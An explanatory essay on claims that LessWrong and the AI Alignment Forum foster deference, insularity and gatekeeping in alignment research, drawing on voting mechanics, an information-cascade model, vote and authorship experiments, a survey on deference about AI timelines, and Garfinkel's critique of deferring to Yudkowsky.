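# Deference, insularity and gatekeeping in forum-based alignment research: the charges and the replies

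## What is forum-based reputation in alignment research, and what do its critics charge?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence act according to human values. Much of the early work appeared on two linked websites rather than in journals. LessWrong is a public forum on rationality and AI, where anyone can register and submit a post, subject to moderation. The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller site for alignment research, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong. Forum-based reputation is the standing a researcher could earn there through posts, votes and replies from respected readers, without a degree or a published paper. Critics argue that this system gave a few well-known people too much say over which ideas the field took seriously and who got to take part. Defenders answer that anyone could post and argue in public.

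### Why the field grew up on a forum

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about human reasoning and its errors on a group blog, Overcoming Bias. According to *LessWrong FAQ*, he moved to a new community blog, LessWrong, in 2009, and his essays drew a large readership. The site was about rationality, but Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and he set up LessWrong as MIRI's property. He did so partly because he thought better reasoning would help people think about AI, according to a footnote in *New User's Guide to LessWrong*.

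Universities paid little attention to alignment. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the online publication Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote it off as "very fringe". In the same article, *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compared academics' suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. People who wanted to discuss alignment seriously went where others were already discussing it.

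Pablo (2022), in a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the Alignment Forum's test version to 10 July 2018 and its official launch to 29 October 2018. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which had existed since about 2015. The LessWrong team built the new site and still runs it. In *Welcome & FAQ!*, the Forum's guide for visitors, the team argued that a field without agreed methods needed immediate publication and ratings from many readers more than it needed journals.

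Some names recur throughout the dispute. They belong to senior figures, meaning people whose judgement many in the field treat as evidence, whatever their formal post:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-founded MIRI.
- Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and later became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, popularised the thought experiment of an AI that maximises paperclips.
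- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.
- Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote a widely recommended series of posts on value learning.
- Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote "Embedded Agency", a series on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on.
- Oliver Habryka announced the Alignment Forum with colleagues in 2018 and helps to run both sites.

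Several of them are also known for a research agenda, a programme of work based on one view of the alignment problem and how to solve it.

### The path of a post

Suppose a graduate student with no contacts in the field writes a post about alignment. She opens a LessWrong account in less than a minute and submits it. Because it is her first post, a moderator reads it before it goes live, looking for a clear introduction, sound reasoning and some sign that she knows what other users have already written on the subject. The *New User's Guide* warns of "particularly high standards" for newcomers who write about AI. If the moderators reject the post, they usually explain why. They also show it on a public page, which they introduced in *[New] Rejected Content Section* so that users could check their decisions.

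Newer rules restrict text written by AI. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from submitting any. Established users may include it, but the 2026 rules in *New LessWrong Editor* require them to put it in labelled blocks, and software rejects posts that score too high on a test for unmarked AI writing. Light editing by a language model is still acceptable.

Users vote on each published post. The total is the post's karma, and a user's karma is the total for everything they have written. Users with more karma have stronger votes. The *LessWrong FAQ* justifies this on the grounds that people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than new sign-ups. An ordinary upvote counts for at most two points, according to a commenter on the FAQ, but users can also cast strong votes. The homepage weighs karma against age, so popular posts stay in view longer.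 Moderators also pick about three "curated" posts a week and email them to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. A post can therefore reach a large audience if many readers like it, or if a few moderators or users with strong votes do.

Readers can rate a comment's quality separately from whether they agree with it, so they can reward a good argument for an unpopular view. Authors with more than 2,000 karma can delete comments on their own frontpage posts and ban particular users from those posts.

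The next step is promotion, in which a member or moderator makes a LessWrong post or comment appear on the Alignment Forum. The student's post then has a second karma score, specific to the Alignment Forum, and she can answer comments on it there. Since August 2021, non-members like her have also been able to submit work to the Forum directly. *Welcome & FAQ!* promises a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation for a refusal. The post appears on LessWrong whatever the decision.

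According to the FAQ, the Forum has 50 to 100 members, and only they can post without review. Even people who work on alignment for a living are likely to be invited only after several existing members are excited by their work. This is because any member can promote other people's posts, "kind of like a curator". By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed to the Forum, so most contributors were not members.

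These are still the written rules in 2026, because the site still shows its August 2021 FAQ. Readers have complained that parts of the FAQ are out of date, and an administrator agreed. The membership figure is five years old.

In practice, admission was less formal. A moderator replying to a new member in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* named three routes: writing LessWrong comments that earn promotion, already being known to the moderator for good alignment work, and attending an event whose participants the team thought should get membership. A stranger can take the first route, but the other two favour people who are already known. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* is a public complaint from a researcher whom the moderators refused.

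The sites' customs also push writers to cite each other's work. Moderators advise newcomers to link to earlier LessWrong posts, and "not addressing relevant prior discussion" is one of their standard reasons for rejection. Scholars normally expect writers to address prior work, but the discussion the moderators have in mind is mostly on LessWrong. The Forum's FAQ recommends four series, by Garrabrant and Demski, Christiano, Shah, and Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind. One reader commented that they had followed this advice literally in late 2021, starting with "Embedded Agency" because it was listed first, and had found it a confusing introduction. The reader had not realised that there was anything important to read beyond the four. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates how an editor's choice could shape what a newcomer takes the field to be.

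The last step, from reputation to a grant or a job, is the hardest to document, and the closest evidence is indirect. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to assess a random person from the internet. A frequent poster whose work he had read would presumably have an advantage, though Altair was talking about acquaintance in general, not karma. Transformer also describes funders and researchers living and working in the same few buildings. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI.

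### Three charges and a reply

The first complaint is about deference, which means adopting or leaning towards a view because of who holds it rather than because of the argument for it. Suppose a reader judges a research agenda on its arguments alone and finds it weak. That is her independent impression. She then learns that Christiano thinks highly of the agenda, and she revises her opinion upwards. This can be sensible, since he may have seen something she missed. Critics charge that in alignment research the opinion of senior people too often replaced argument. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has said something similar about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network through its internal parts. He attributed its popularity to the sentiments of the leadership of Anthropic, an AI company, and of associated grantmakers. He was criticising the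 influence of a company and its funders, which need not involve the forums.

Insularity is a group's habit of reading, citing, hiring and reviewing mainly its own members. Transformer's long article on this charge describes a community whose members train, fund, publish and often live together, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Krueger had collected some of the reasons in a 2023 LessWrong post on why safety researchers outside academia did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. One answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the charge does not come from a hostile outsider.

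Gatekeeping is control over who may publish, be heard or be counted as a researcher. Critics point to the Alignment Forum's small membership, its moderators' discretion and the amount of LessWrong culture a newcomer must absorb. The *New User's Guide* compares knowledge of Yudkowsky's early essays to the calculus that people at a mathematics conference take for granted, but an academic with a strong result on neural networks may never have heard of those essays.

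Deference, insularity and gatekeeping are separate charges, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. A forum can publish everyone and still let three people's opinions settle every argument. A closed seminar can read widely and argue without regard for rank. A community may ignore outside journals simply because its members are in a hurry, even if nobody is being kept out.

The main reply is that the forums opened the field to newcomers. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind both sites, makes this case in its fundraising appeal for 2026. It says that in 2017 a newcomer could hardly learn alignment from public materials, or needed more than 200 hours to do so. The field depended on private conversations with a few core researchers, mainly around MIRI and Christiano. The Alignment Forum was meant to end that dependence, and Lightcone says that by 2020 many people could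 get into the field with 20 to 30 hours of reading. Shah was more measured that year, judging that the Forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

These are estimates from an organisation asking for donations, and the hours do not come from any study. Still, the reply is a strong answer to the charge of gatekeeping, because people who could read the arguments in public and answer them in their own posts had an opening that private conversations in Berkeley did not give them. The reply is much weaker against the charge of deference, since readers who have learned whom to trust may skip a stranger's argument even on an open site. On insularity the effect is mixed, because holding the debate in one public place lets outsiders in but also gives insiders less reason to leave.

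### The forums' weight in 2026

Alignment research depends less on the forums than it did in 2018. Transformer reports that companies and non-profits do a growing share of the work, and that training programmes offer newcomers another way in. Applications to one of these, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold over three years. A newcomer whom the Alignment Forum ignores can now apply to work with a MATS mentor, although the program's admission rate is close to Harvard's.

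A large literature also exists outside the forums. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 438 papers on safety and reliability from academic AI institutions and 255 from corporate ones between January 2020 and March 2025, after adjusting for authorship. That category is broader than alignment, and the figures don't show what share of alignment ideas still starts on a forum. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, while acknowledging that they are central places for discussion "within certain communities". The forums would seem marginal to a reader of either work, though they might seem central to someone working in a Berkeley non-profit.

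Lightcone reports that 2025 was LessWrong's busiest year, with almost twice as many users as in previous years and about 65 percent more visits and page views. New submissions more than tripled, but much of that was AI-written text that broke the site's rules, so the increase is weak evidence of more research. Lightcone also claims that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Lightcone is not a neutral judge of this, but Transformer, which is much more critical, also calls LessWrong a de facto gathering place for many alignment researchers and notes that some publish their findings there first.

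The sites' finances are less secure than their readership. Lightcone Infrastructure said it would expect to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. Its donation page for *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised against a goal of $2 million.

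## How can the attention of a few senior readers decide what others take seriously?

LessWrong publishes more than anyone can read, so its users choose from a list. The site's team noted in *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* that someone scanning the list sees only a post's title, karma and author unless they open it or hover over it. Senior readers can therefore affect what everybody else reads by changing a post's karma or putting their own name on it, without having to remove anything or win an argument.

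### Five channels

Senior readers influence others most visibly through votes, and strong votes, which take a longer click, vary most in weight. According to a table on the site by jimrandomh, a member of the LessWrong team, a strong vote is worth 1 point from a new account, 6 from a user with 1,000 karma, 10 from one with 25,000 and 16 from one with 500,000. With one strong upvote, a user with 25,000 karma can cancel ten newcomers' ordinary downvotes, worth one point each.

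Vote strength also grows much more slowly than karma. Three users with 1,000 karma each can outvote the most powerful account the table allows, by 18 points to 16. Karma is also a poor measure of expertise in alignment, because users earn it for everything they write. One user complained that their technical comments got about a tenth of the karma of their comments on Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. A respected researcher who seldom posts may therefore have a weaker vote than a popular essayist.

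Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, which runs on the same software, have argued over whether it is fair to weight votes by karma. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, one user objected that a new user's strong vote counted for 2 points and an established user's for 8, and added that the power went to their own head. They pointed to a reasonable comment whose score would have been negative without their strong upvote. Another user replied that weighted votes help keep moderation sustainable, and that they usually agreed when a post's score fell below zero.

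Placement on the front page multiplies the effect of early votes. The ranking favours newer posts, so ten points in the first hour help a post more than ten points the next day. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor, described a case involving his own comment criticising people's deference to Yudkowsky on strategy, which stood at 31 karma from 15 votes. When another user took the score as a sign that readers had found the comment valuable, Dai cautioned that a strong upvote "early or immediately" had put it in the "Popular Comments" section of the front page, where people may have upvoted it without following the discussion it came from.

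Dai did not say who cast the first vote, and he could not know how many of the other votes came from people who saw the comment on the front page. The comment may have deserved every point. But he was arguing against his own interest, and one enthusiastic reader whose vote carries a lot of weight is enough to start the sequence he described.

Promotion to the Alignment Forum adds a second audience and gives more discretion to fewer people. Any member could promote a comment, but at one point only eight people, including Garrabrant, Demski, Shah, Ngo and Habryka, could promote a non-member's post. Other members could suggest posts, which a moderator usually handled. Four of those five also wrote, alone or together, series that the Forum recommended to newcomers. They were well qualified to choose, but this meant the same few people were writing the standard reading and deciding what was added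 to it.

A reply from a well-known person works differently from a vote because replies are signed and votes are anonymous. Any new comment briefly returns a post to the site's feed of recent discussion. If the comment is Christiano's, readers also learn that he thought the post worth answering, and some will open it for that reason. A critical reply can have the opposite effect if readers assume his objection settles the matter. Replies still have a great advantage over votes because they usually give reasons, so readers can check whether Christiano's objection is any good.

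Citation by senior writers directs attention more slowly, but its effect lasts longer. A post leaves the front page within days, but a link in a widely read series can bring it readers for years. Moderators expect newcomers to address earlier discussion, so the posts that senior writers cite tend to become ones everybody has to cite. By then a new reader can hardly tell whether a post became standard because it was correct or because an influential writer linked to it.

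### A cascade in numbers

These channels could help good work find readers, but they could also mislead a group of sensible people. Suppose someone posts a new research agenda that is equally likely to be worth pursuing or not. A senior reader judges such questions correctly 80% of the time. Every other reader is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The senior reader comments first and calls the agenda promising.

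The second reader has studied the post and thinks it is weak, but the senior reader liked it. If the agenda is good, the chance that the senior would like it and she would not is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. If it is bad, the chance of the same disagreement is 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14. The probability that the agenda is good is therefore 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, so she rationally comments that it looks promising.

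The third reader sees two favourable comments, but he learns nothing about the agenda from the second, because the second reader would have written it whatever she privately thought. He is therefore in the same position she was in and follows the senior too, as does everyone after him. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and their own evidence stops reaching the group. After fifty more comments the thread looks like overwhelming agreement, but it still reflects only the senior's evidence. However many people join in, the group is wrong whenever the senior is wrong, which is 20% of the time.

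Now suppose that eleven ordinary readers write down their opinions before seeing anyone else's, and the majority decides. The group errs only if six or more of them are wrong, which happens about 8% of the time. The majority is therefore much more reliable than the senior reader, even though each member is less reliable.

Nobody in the cascade is servile or careless. Two ordinary readers who speak first and agree are enough to start a cascade, but a senior figure can start one alone.

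The remedy is for readers to report their independent impressions. The second reader can still back the agenda, but she adds that on the arguments alone she had found it weak. Suppose the third reader had also found it weak. He now weighs 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 against 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7, and the probability that the agenda is good falls to about 42%. Two honest doubts have outweighed the senior's approval. In this example the senior's opinion deserves about 1.6 times the weight of an ordinary reader's, and a group that knows everyone's impression can weigh them accordingly:

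| Ordinary readers | Error if all follow the senior | Error of the readers' majority | Error if the group weighs everyone's impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 22% | 15% |
| 5 | 20% | 16% | 12% |
| 11 | 20% | 8% | 6% |
| 21 | 20% | 3% | 2% |

The post Dai was commenting on made a less demanding proposal, that people say when they are deferring. Its author wished he had told people that he worked on decision theory in 2016 mainly because Yudkowsky did. A label like this adds no evidence about the agenda, so the error in the example would stay at 20%, but it stops readers from mistaking fifty copies of one opinion for fifty opinions. That matters because real people, unlike the third reader, do not always work out who was copying whom.

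### When following the senior is the better policy

An ordinary reader who has only a senior reader's opinion and her own to go on should follow the senior reader's, because doing so makes her right 80% of the time instead of 70%. The damage comes from losing her own impression, which she can avoid by reporting it even when she acts on the senior reader's opinion.

With only three readers, even a majority vote is slightly less accurate than the senior reader alone. Pooling everyone's impressions would be more accurate, but it requires three more people to read the post closely, and a 5-point gain may not be worth their time. A graduate student choosing which of twenty agendas to read about first has good reason to ask someone experienced.

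The advantage of numbers also shrinks when readers share their sources. If all eleven learned the subject from the same introduction, they may make the same mistake. Suppose that on some questions all eleven repeat the same impression, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the rest they judge independently. Once the shared questions exceed about 55% of all questions, the majority does worse than the senior. This could plausibly happen on a site that sends newcomers to the same four series.

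Following an expert is also the better choice when the expert is much more accurate than everyone else. A senior reader who was wrong 5% of the time would do better than the majority of eleven, which would be wrong 8% of the time.

But readers have to know how reliable a senior figure is. An alignment researcher's judgement of an agenda may go untested for a decade, whereas weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. If readers believe a senior figure is right 80% of the time and he is really right 60% of the time, they will all follow him and be wrong 40% of the time, more often than if each had judged alone.

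The model leaves out the best feature of a forum, which is that people post arguments as well as verdicts. A newcomer who finds an error in a proof doesn't need a reputation, because others can check it. The model more closely fits questions of taste and priority, such as whether an agenda is promising or a post is worth an hour's reading, because readers often have little to go on besides each other's verdicts.

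### Experiments on votes

It is hard to tell from observation alone whether early votes influence later ones, because a comment that keeps getting upvotes may be good or may just have had a lucky start. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor separated these explanations with a randomized experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote on one another's comments. Over five months and 101,281 comments, they gave a random selection of new comments a false upvote, gave others a false downvote, and left the rest alone. Because the groups did not differ systematically in quality, any later difference between them could be attributed to the false vote.

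The first person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched one. By the end, comments given a false upvote had average scores 25% higher than untouched ones. They were also 30% more likely to reach a very high score, according to MIT News. False downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but other users corrected them, and the two effects cancelled out.

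An early vote might change people's opinions, or it might only draw more voters. Taylor explained in his blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that the researchers could follow the same users over time and see how each group voted under different conditions. The false votes drew more voters, but they also raised the share of upvotes within groups of users. He concluded that changed opinions accounted for at least a significant part of the result.

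The effect appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in comments on economics, IT, entertainment or general news. Nobody knows which of these subjects a dispute about alignment most resembles. A technical argument about neural networks may be closer to IT, while a dispute over which agenda deserves support may be closer to politics.

The site also did not sort comments by popularity, so the experiment measured the effect of seeing a score without the extra exposure that a high score can bring. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the findings, notes that LessWrong does sort comments this way and infers that the bias would be worse there.

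That is plausible, but a later experiment on Reddit, which ranks by score, makes it less certain. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) cast random votes on posts within an hour of their appearing, then collected the final scores four days later and subtracted their own votes. Across 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and made a post about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000 or more. A downvote lowered the average score by 5%. For comments, upvotes did not raise the average score, but downvotes lowered it by 37%, with no sign of the correction that Muchnik and colleagues had seen.

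The two experiments are good evidence that a single arbitrary vote can change a final score, but weak evidence of how much, or in which direction, it would change one on another site. On LessWrong the effect could be larger, because one strong vote may be worth ten ordinary ones and far fewer people vote, or smaller, because users there know about this bias and discuss it. All votes in both experiments were anonymous, so neither could show the effect of a famous name.

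### An experiment on names

The best evidence on the effect of authors' names comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes technical standards for the internet. Like the forums, it lets anyone submit a document and reviews submissions in public. Its members received about 80 new or revised drafts a week, averaging 23 pages each, so they too had to choose what to read.

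The IETF announced each draft by email with its authors' names. Around 2000, its clerks began replacing some of the names with "et al." when they were busy, usually just before a meeting. In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) used this as a natural experiment, comparing drafts whose announcements showed a high-status author's name with drafts whose announcements hid it. They counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired an IETF working group, a position similar to a journal editor's.

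Drafts from the busy weeks might have been worse, or received less attention, whoever wrote them. Simcoe and Waguespack allowed for this by subtracting the fall in publication rates when "et al." hid ordinary authors from the fall when it hid chairs. Their sample included 3,719 drafts that individuals had submitted on their own initiative between 2000 and 2003, of which only about 7% were published.

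Drafts were 10 percentage points more likely to be published when a chair was visible among the authors. Hiding the chair's name removed 6.6 of those points, about two-thirds of the advantage. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), raised that estimate to as much as three-quarters. This is a large effect for such a small change, because anyone who opened the draft could still see all the names on its first page. However, the result is based on only 127 drafts with a hidden chair.

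Names seem to have helped drafts by attracting attention. People discussed a draft on more mailing lists when the announcement showed the chair's name. More discussion gives authors more chances to fix problems, so a draft announced with a famous name may end up better than one announced without it.

The effect disappeared for 1,326 drafts that belonged to the IETF's working groups. The groups had often commissioned these drafts, members already took them seriously, and nearly half were published. For alignment research, this suggests that a famous name matters most when people are deciding what to open, and that an author's rank should matter less once a post has several careful readers.

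### Merit or herding?

The attention may still be deserved. Most of the IETF's chairs had done significant work, so a reader who used their names as a guide may have been choosing well. When Simcoe and Waguespack added authors' past publications to the analysis, the effect of hiding a name depended on the author's publication record and no longer on being a chair, so readers may have been responding to past achievements.

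Simcoe and Waguespack used a test from the economics of discrimination to examine whether reviewers favored known names because their work was better. If reviewers are lenient with well-known authors, the weakest drafts they accept from those authors should be worse than the weakest they accept from unknowns. Simcoe and Waguespack measured quality by later citations. Within the IETF, published documents by chairs were cited more than other published documents. They were not cited more in US patents, whose writers had no reason to flatter a chair, and the results for academic journals were unclear. The researchers tentatively concluded that the preference for known names was a reasonable guide to quality, though the extra citations within the IETF may have been partly a mark of respect.

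Anyone who repeats this test on alignment research should therefore count success outside the forums. Replications by independent laboratories would be better evidence than links from other LessWrong posts. Even then, if attention improves work, a favoured agenda may succeed because people favoured it, and the test can't measure how well a neglected one would have done with the same attention.

The LessWrong team could get cleaner evidence by hiding authors' names and karma from a random group of readers and comparing their votes with everyone else's. If senior figures' posts are popular on their merits, they should do about as well with readers who cannot see who wrote them. Regular readers would recognise some authors by their style, which would make the effect of names look smaller than it is. According to Glenski and Weninger, Wu and Huberman made a similar comparison for ratings, using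 one platform that showed earlier ratings and one that hid them until the user had voted. Opinions followed regular patterns where the ratings were hidden, and became either neutral or polarised where users could see them.

An easier method is to ask people privately what they would think if they set aside everyone else's opinion. One survey has already asked people in the field how far they defer on AI timelines. In the cascade example, if the senior reader likes a research agenda, every public comment is favourable, whether the agenda is good or bad. Asked privately, about 70% of the readers would favour a good agenda and about 30% would favour a bad one.

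## How much do people in the field defer, and to whom?

The best figures on deference in the field are about AI timelines, forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most human work, will arrive. In October 2022 Sam Clarke, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, noticed that people kept asking one another for their timelines but seldom explained how they had reached them. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that these people had learned everything they knew about timelines from "the same (e.g.) ten people", but that each treated the others' forecasts as separate evidence.

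A commenter on his post mentioned multiplying odds as a rule for combining independent opinions. Suppose a forecaster tells a newcomer with no opinion of her own that the chance of AGI by 2040 is 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. She should then say 60% too. If ten people who each worked it out separately tell her 60%, multiplying the odds takes her to about 98%. But if nine of them are repeating what the tenth told them, she should still say 60%.

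Clarke worried about this kind of overconfidence. He also thought that groups of friends might settle on similar dates for no good reason, though he allowed that different groups could usefully work from different assumptions. People who never discuss whom they defer to also have no occasion to check whether they are deferring to the right person.

Another commenter had seen such a chain in 2018, when more than a dozen people told them that AI would soon reach a certain level of capability. Asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter talked to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, so those who trusted him did well. But almost nobody in the chain could or would explain the reasoning, and their forecasts were mostly repeats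 of his.

### The timelines survey

Clarke's post also invited readers to take a survey naming the sources they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines, and 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered. Clarke (2023) reported in *Deference on AI timelines* that two answers were each at least twice as common as any other. One was "myself", meaning the respondent's independent impression. The other was Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy whose report, known as "Bio Anchors", used comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power AGI would need.

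Four people came next: Christiano, Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had suggested the survey to Clarke. Respondents named each of them at least roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. When Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed a little, but the same names stayed at the top.

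Some of these sources are not independent. In *AI timelines deference*, mccaffary, who analysed the answers with Clarke, grouped people who had written a report together or repeatedly expressed similar views in public. Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bio Anchors report formed an Open Philanthropy cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI formed another, and Kokotajlo had a category to himself. The Open Philanthropy cluster was much larger than the MIRI one, since Cotra alone received more mentions than MIRI and LessWrong's founder, Yudkowsky, combined.

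Clarke's guess of ten people looks about right for the respondents who deferred to somebody. Five names stood out, and three of them belonged to one cluster. But he had expected less variety in the rest of the list and fewer people claiming a view of their own.

There is some reason to doubt those claims. Clarke thought people with their own views might have been more eager to respond because "it's cool to say you have inside views". A commenter, jtm, added that even anonymous respondents may not want to admit to having no view, and suggested that the survey measured whom people claim to defer to. One respondent later wrote on LessWrong that they might have answered "inside view" when they had confusion, strong intuitions and beliefs picked up from the people around them. They thought their timelines were still heavily influenced by Cotra saying 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo saying five to seven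 years.

Deference can also be second-hand. Clarke suspected that some respondents who named a friend outside the main clusters had named someone who follows Cotra. Because of both problems, the survey probably understates how much people defer to the best-known forecasters.

Other limitations could push the result either way. Anyone could answer, and people who respond to a post about deference may think about it more than most. Clarke asked for a ranking, not weights, so a respondent who copied Cotra's date and one who moved a year towards it could give the same answer. He also let respondents decide how much work they had to do before someone else's view counted as their own, so one who had skimmed Cotra's report might have answered "Cotra" or "myself".

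The commenter who brought up the rule about odds proposed a better experiment. Researchers would ask people how likely some claim about AI was, show them another person's estimate, and then ask again. They could compare the change with what the rule recommends, and vary whether the estimate came from an expert in the field, a professor in another field, or a layperson. This would measure how strongly people defer and to whom.

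Respondents gave less weight than Clarke had expected to Metaculus, a forecasting website, and to surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. He was pleased about both. He argued that many of the AI researchers had given inconsistent answers, and that forecasting AGI was not their job or something they practised. It was not the main job of most of the people his respondents preferred, either. A commenter on his earlier post had warned of "anti-deference", in which people in AI safety reject a view because an outsider such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds it, or ignore whole fields such as cognitive science and the history of technology. Clarke's survey cannot show whether his respondents were doing this or had soundly judged that the researchers Grace surveyed were poor forecasters. Vasco Grilo pointed out in a comment that Epoch, a research organisation that tracks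 trends in AI, had given more weight than Clarke's respondents to Metaculus and to a forecasting group called Samotsvety, and less to Cotra.

All these answers are about when AGI will arrive. Someone can take their timeline from Cotra and their research agenda from Christiano, or defer on timelines because they have spent all their time thinking about something else.

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey. The closest thing since then is a poll of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, in February 2026. The organisers published forecasts from 59 people, but did not ask respondents whose forecasts they relied on. The middle half of these respondents put the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2036. Estimates of the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100 ranged from 5%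 to 95%.

Such a wide range of risk estimates is hard to explain if everyone is copying the same person. The narrow range of dates for AGI is easier to explain by copying, but the respondents had also seen much of the same evidence, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take up this work. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views, recommended memos by prominent members of the group, polled the invitees, and then announced what leaders in the field agreed on. One organiser accepted that the memos may have influenced some people but thought many had probably answered before reading them.

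### Garfinkel's case against extra weight for Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky was one of several influences on people's views about timelines. Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Clarke's, thought that people deferred too much to Yudkowsky on a different question, how likely AI is to kill everyone. Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who was smart and had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he noted that Yudkowsky had not asked anyone to defer to him and had often warned against too much deference.

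Garfinkel's evidence was a series of predictions and arguments:

- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, writing an AI that would improve its own code and soon transform the world. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.
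- In the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50% and wrote as if the case were nearly decisive. His argument relied on AI improving very suddenly, which many researchers later came to doubt.
- In 2016 he gave a prominent place in an introduction to AI risk to "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to predict how an advanced AI would behave. Shah and others later argued that the theorems imply little or nothing about this.

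Garfinkel counted only the nanotechnology and 2001 predictions as clear failures. He granted that it might be unfair to bring up something Yudkowsky wrote at 20, but thought it relevant because, like Yudkowsky's current belief, it was a confident and unusual prediction that a new technology would soon kill everyone. Finally, he complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account. Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2003, but Garfinkel thought this was mainly because he had been slow to see how hard alignment was.

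Even if Garfinkel was right about the record, this would matter little unless people were deferring to Yudkowsky, and deference is hard to tell apart from persuasion. One Effective Altruism Forum user said that two ideas popularised by Bostrom and Yudkowsky were "more or less doctrines" on LessWrong: that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and that most goals would lead it to seek power and resources. The user recalled that people who questioned such ideas used to be told to read Yudkowsky's essays, though this had become rarer. Another user disagreed, citing the joke that LessWrong users like nothing better than disagreeing with Yudkowsky, and argued that when good ideas persuade a lot of people, it looks like deference from the outside.

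Garfinkel thought he had found a case that separated the two. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay on LessWrong, known as "Death with Dignity", in which he treated human extinction as virtually certain and suggested that people could at best hope to die with dignity. The essay caused a great stir, though Garfinkel pointed out in a later comment that it contained no substantial new arguments. Yudkowsky published those separately some weeks later. Garfinkel could not imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as much effect. If readers changed their minds, it must have been because Yudkowsky held that view.

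This is good evidence that his opinion mattered to people, but weaker evidence that they adopted it. Readers may have been upset that a man who had worked on the problem for two decades was giving up hope, even if they didn't think he was right. Some had probably already been persuaded by his older arguments and were responding to how bluntly he now put the conclusion. Nobody seems to have asked readers for their estimates before and after the essay, which would have shown how much their views changed.

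Garfinkel had called the examples in his post "cherry-picked" from the start, but he also later said he should have explained how he picked them. A few years before writing it, he had read a lot of old papers and mailing-list discussions and came away with the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. The examples were the first that came to mind. When he realised he could not defend the general claim without a lot more work, he dropped it and kept the examples.

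Garfinkel also agreed that it would be fair to call his main thesis "importantly under-supported". One reason to trust Yudkowsky is that he had probably thought about the subject longer than anyone else, and another is that he had invented many of the arguments. Garfinkel had listed some of Yudkowsky's mistakes but had not worked out how they weighed against those reasons. After comments from Shah and Habryka, he thought he might remove the example about coherence arguments.

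He still maintained that Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic predictions, and that being early to an idea does not make someone reliable. For example, the first person to take seriously the idea that covid leaked from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers may be attached to their theory, and may have reached it first because they were more confident than the evidence allowed.

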